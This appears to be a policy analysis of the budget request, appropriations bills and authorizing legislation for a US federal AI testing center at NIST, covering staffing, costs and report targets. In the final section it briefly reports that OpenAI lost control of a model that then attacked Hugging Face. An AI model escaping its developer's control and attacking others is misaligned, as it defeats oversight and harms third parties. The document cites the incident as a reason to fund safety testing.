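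Kratsios and Cairncross can press for a larger appropriation but cannot provide one. The administration proposed the FY2027 increase months before the reported transfer plan, so the increase is not evidence that the move is working. The FY2028 request, due in February 2027, will be the first that the new supervisors have had a full chance to influence.

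## The 2027 budget request and the bills to enlarge the center

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise the center's funding from about $11 million to $27 million in FY2027. House appropriators proposed up to $15 million in May. The Senate committee did not publish its draft until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year, but would not provide the money.

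### The only increase in a shrinking budget

The request would cut NIST from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. Two-thirds of that difference is earmarks. Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget would fall 28%, from $1,183.9 million to $853.9 million. The largest single cut is the $175 million for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers.

NIST lists only one program increase, $16.053 million for the center. Nine other research programs would lose a combined $145.1 million, about nine times that amount. Quantum science would lose 32% of what it needs to continue its present work, and biotechnology would lose 35%.

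The request lists no position cuts for any of the nine programs. In quantum science and biotechnology, NIST plans to cut contracts, grants, supplies and equipment instead. Scientists in those programs would have much less to work with, which would give the program heads a strong reason to compete for any AI money that Congress does not reserve for the center.

The increase is also small by Commerce Department standards. The administration asked for an extra $215 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That is about 13 times the increase for the center and would nearly double the bureau's budget.

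### Two different sums of $11 million

The $27 million has three parts:

- $11 million, the center's existing base
- $11 million more for rapid tests of American and foreign models, covering their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security
- $5 million more for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values"

The center already has a base of $11 million, and the request would add another $11 million for testing. The two sums are easy to confuse. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, describes the requested increase as including "a base of $11 million" for testing.

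The center's total is $27 million in the formal request, but in June 2026 Szakal and NIST's budget director, Thomas Gates, showed it growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. They seem to have added the $17.0 million increase for NIST's whole AI line, which includes $0.947 million for rising costs. The center's $11 million base probably already includes that money, in which case they counted it twice.

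NIST's AI budget would rise to $73.0 million, with all of the increase going to the center. The rest of NIST's AI work would get about $46 million, roughly what it had in FY2026.

### What the increase would pay for

| Type of cost | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.1 | 32% |
| Research contracts and other services | 5.7 | 35% |
| Equipment, its maintenance, and supplies | 2.4 | 15% |
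| Communications and utilities | 1.9 | 12% |
| Grants | 0.8 | 5% |
| Travel, transport and printing | 0.1 | 1% |
| Total | 16.1 | 100% |

In the Biden administration's FY2025 request for AI, pay and benefits made up 12% of the increase and grants 29%. That request covered all of NIST's AI programs, so the comparison is rough, but the new plan clearly puts a larger share of the money into the government's own staff.

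The 34 new positions count as only 25 FTEs in the first year because NIST deducted a quarter for vacancies and late starts. Once all 34 people work a full year, pay and benefits would cost about $6.8 million, $1.7 million more than in the first year. If the total stayed at $27 million, the center would have to take the difference from contracts, equipment or other spending.

| Job | At $143,913 | At $169,279 |
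|---|---|---|
| AI research scientist | 3 | 2 |
| AI evaluations scientist | 3 | 2 |
| Research engineer or scientist | 2 | 2 |
| Computer scientist | 2 | 1 |
| IT specialist | 2 | 1 |
| Senior cyber offense specialist | 1 | 1 |
| Member of technical staff | 1 | 1 |
| Physical scientist | 2 | 0 |
| Data scientist | 2 | 0 |
| AI standards architect | 1 | 0 |
| Program manager | 1 | 0 |
| Management and program analyst | 1 | 0 |

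The other three positions are for administrative and technical support, at $77,771.

The request cites chemical and biological threats as a reason for the increase, but no job title mentions chemistry or biology. The physical scientists could include chemists, and an evaluations scientist could be a biologist. If not, the center would have to buy that expertise through its contracts or borrow it from other agencies. Only two of the 34 jobs are explicitly for people who know how to carry out cyberattacks, although cyber tests are a large part of the center's work.

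### Eight reports or four

NIST proposes to judge the increase by how many test reports on frontier models, the most advanced ones, the center publishes each year.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The lower target would not require any growth. The center published at least four model evaluations in 2026.

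The higher target implies that each report would cost slightly more at first. In 2027, the center's whole budget would come to about $2.8 million per report without the increase and $3.4 million with it. By 2029, both figures would be about $2.2 million. These are not true costs per report, because the budget also covers guidelines and standards work, but NIST evidently expects the extra money to produce more reports at about the same cost each.

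A count of published reports is also an odd way to measure an office that does some of its work in secret. The count would leave out a classified test that led a developer to fix a dangerous flaw but include a short report on a weak model. NIST set these targets about two months before officials reportedly told the center to pause its public reports. If officials still restrict what the center can publish about American models, it could reach eight reports a year only by testing many more foreign ones.

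### The House offer

The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, along party lines (Bloomberg Government, *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill*, 2026). The bill, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets $1.0 billion for the laboratory account and has no separate line for the center. The committee's accompanying report provides "up to $15,000,000" for the center (House Appropriations Committee, 2026).

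| $ million | FY2026 | Request | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories (STRS), without earmarks | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Of which the center | Up to 10 | 27 | Up to 15 |
| Support for manufacturers | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Repairs | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |

The House total for NIST is $446 million above the request. The committee would spend the difference on manufacturers and earmarks, and would give the laboratories slightly less than the administration requested.

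The committee also wants NIST to spend at least as much on quantum science as the $90.0 million it had in FY2026, while the request was for $62.0 million. The rest of the laboratory account would therefore have to absorb the whole $118.5 million cut. The center's spending ceiling would rise while the account that funds it shrank, and NIST could limit the cuts to its other programs by spending less than $15 million on the center.

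NIST must use part of the $15 million for a new grant program on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify a chip's location, which could help officials detect smuggling. The committee did not set an amount for the grants. If the grants took $5 million, the center would have $10 million left, the same as before, to run the grant program and do everything else.

The report also assigns AI work to NIST as a whole. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the agency would have to publish a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their use, and guidance on the risks of open-source models. The committee mentions the center in connection with the framework. It also wants NIST to help small businesses and continue working on standards for AI agents. NIST could give much of this work to its Information Technology Laboratory, but that laboratory lost nearly a quarter of its staff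 in 2025.

### The Senate draft and the wait for a budget

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its bill and explanatory statement on 12 November. It had labeled the bill a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, so the two chambers were still far from agreeing on one text.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields of research it supports at NIST and two other science agencies. It recommends $81.1 billion in total, compared with $77.3 billion in the House version. The larger total makes a compromise easier but would not necessarily help the center. About $421 million of the difference, more than a tenth, is for the census.

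NIST had no full-year appropriation by mid-November, so it was probably running on a continuing resolution, as agencies in that position normally do. It was still issuing new guidance in October and November, which suggests that it was open as usual. Under the usual terms, the center would continue at the previous year's rate, which is at most $10 million a year, or about $1.8 million from 1 October to 5 December. It could also use money left over from earlier years.

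NIST would normally have to wait for a full-year appropriations law before starting an expansion of this size. Its estimate of 25 FTEs in effect assumes that all 34 people start on about 1 January 2027. If they started on 1 July, they would provide 8.5 FTEs in FY2027, and producing eight reports would be very hard. If Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, as it did in FY2025, the center would probably get no increase.

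### H.R. 9363: a basis in law and $20 million a year

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would give the center a basis in law for the first time. The June 2026 text of the bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the center in NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. It would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

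Several provisions bear directly on the center's recent troubles:

- **Tasks.** The law would list the center's duties, including voluntary agreements with developers and both classified and unclassified tests. A secretary could no longer drop them by announcement.
- **Access to the White House.** The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and could send advice directly to the National Security Council. Trump's June order on AI testing did not even mention the center.
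- **Publication.** The director could publish evaluations when he or she thought it appropriate. That would put the decision in the director's hands, but it would not require any report to come out, and publishing a developer's confidential information would need its consent.
- **Budget reports.** Each year the secretary would have to tell two committees of Congress what the center's budget was and which kinds of staff it lacked. The bill does not require the secretary to publish the report, but Congress would at least have an official figure for the center alone.

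The center would get no power to regulate. The secretary could also study whether to move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency. That question matters more now that the White House reportedly wants some of the center's senior staff.

The bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's salary. The limit of 15 would matter much more in an office of 200 people than in one of about 20, where it would have little effect.

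It would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032, or $120 million in all, but the law would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it would expire by early January 2032, about three months into FY2032, and most of that year's $20 million would have no program to fund.

The $20 million is also $7 million less than the administration requested for FY2027. Appropriators often treat an authorized amount as a guide, though they can depart from it, so a law meant to enlarge the center could give them a reason to provide less than the president requested.

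### More duties, the same money

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 in June. According to the House Science Committee, members added three subjects to the center's work by voice vote:

- standards for AI agents
- research on explaining how models reach their results
- assessments of how far AI is automating AI research

They did not add any money. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the authorization to $100 million a year and to remove the limit on technical experts, but withdrew both. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans". She may have meant the center's Technology Modernization Fund award, since NIST has to repay part of it, but the committee's one-line summary does not name the loans.

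Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He withdrew the $100 million amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, but he expected to have a better idea before the full House considered the bill. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more than $20 million but warned against choosing a figure that could "undermine future progress on the bill".

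The unanimous vote therefore shows broad support for keeping the center, but it is much weaker evidence of support for a large budget, because members did not have to vote on one. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends, Obernolte will have to reintroduce it and the committee will have to consider it again.

### The $100 million draft

Obernolte is also working on a much broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 2 June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would override many state AI laws and give the center $100 million a year, the same amount Obernolte later proposed for H.R. 9363.

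| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | $100 million a year, FY2027 to FY2029 |
| Fees | None | From large developers and licensed auditors |
| Location | NIST | Commerce Department; NIST not specified |
| Experts hired under special rules | 15 at most | No limit |
| Power over companies | None | Licenses auditors and refers cases to the Attorney General |
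| Expires | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

The two amounts would pay for different sets of duties. The draft lists 27 duties for the center, including tools for labeling AI-generated content and a list of occupations that need more training. The center would also receive confidential reports of serious safety incidents and license the private auditors who check whether developers follow their own safety plans. The $100 million would therefore have to pay for a kind of supervision the center has never done, as well as for more model tests.

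The draft would also change the center's relationship with developers, who now share unreleased models voluntarily with an office that can't punish them. The center could refer an audit to the Attorney General, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Cautious developers might then share less, even though the draft would bar governments from using information that companies share with the center to regulate them.

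The fees could matter more than the authorization because the center could spend them without a yearly appropriation, which the $100 million would still require. The center could charge auditors and any developer of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to the cost of the work. If five developers split $100 million in fees equally, each would pay $20 million. The fees would remove some of the uncertainty the center has faced over the last three years, but its income would then depend on the companies it tests.

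The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act is an earlier attempt to establish the center in law. Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two other senators first introduced it in 2024, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. It was closer to H.R. 9363 than to the Great American draft, since it would have given the institute a legal basis at NIST and kept its work with companies voluntary.

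### How much the center needs

The main argument for a larger budget is that the government wants the center to do more and more. The Institute for Progress estimated that all of this work would cost up to $84 million a year. At a hearing in July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the cost would probably be closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. That week OpenAI had disclosed that it lost control of one of its models, which then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte saw the attack as proof that the center's work was urgent. Lofgren had already said she would have supported his $100 million amendment.

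Outside groups also want more money. In April the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the center above the FY2026 level, but gave no target. They argued that reliable measurements would build public trust in AI and help American companies compete. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, which already works with the center, and the software company Workday, but none of the leading AI developers. OpenAI and Microsoft had signed the similar letter in 2024.

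Obernolte's own doubt about the figure is the best reason for caution, and the center's record supports it. NIST left a quarter of its AI appropriation uncommitted in FY2025, and by September 2026 the center had stopped hiring. These facts suggest that Congress could provide money faster than the center could use it well, though they don't show that the center has enough.

The administration's request for $27 million is easier to defend than $100 million because it would roughly double or triple the staff and lists jobs and costs that members of Congress can check. At the cost per person in NIST's request, $100 million would pay for about 210 people, or 190 more than the center probably has. If NIST added 34 people a year, the number it plans to add in FY2027, reaching that size would take more than five years, and both House bills would have expired by then. The center could grow faster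 by relying on contractors, but it would still need enough experienced staff of its own to check their work.
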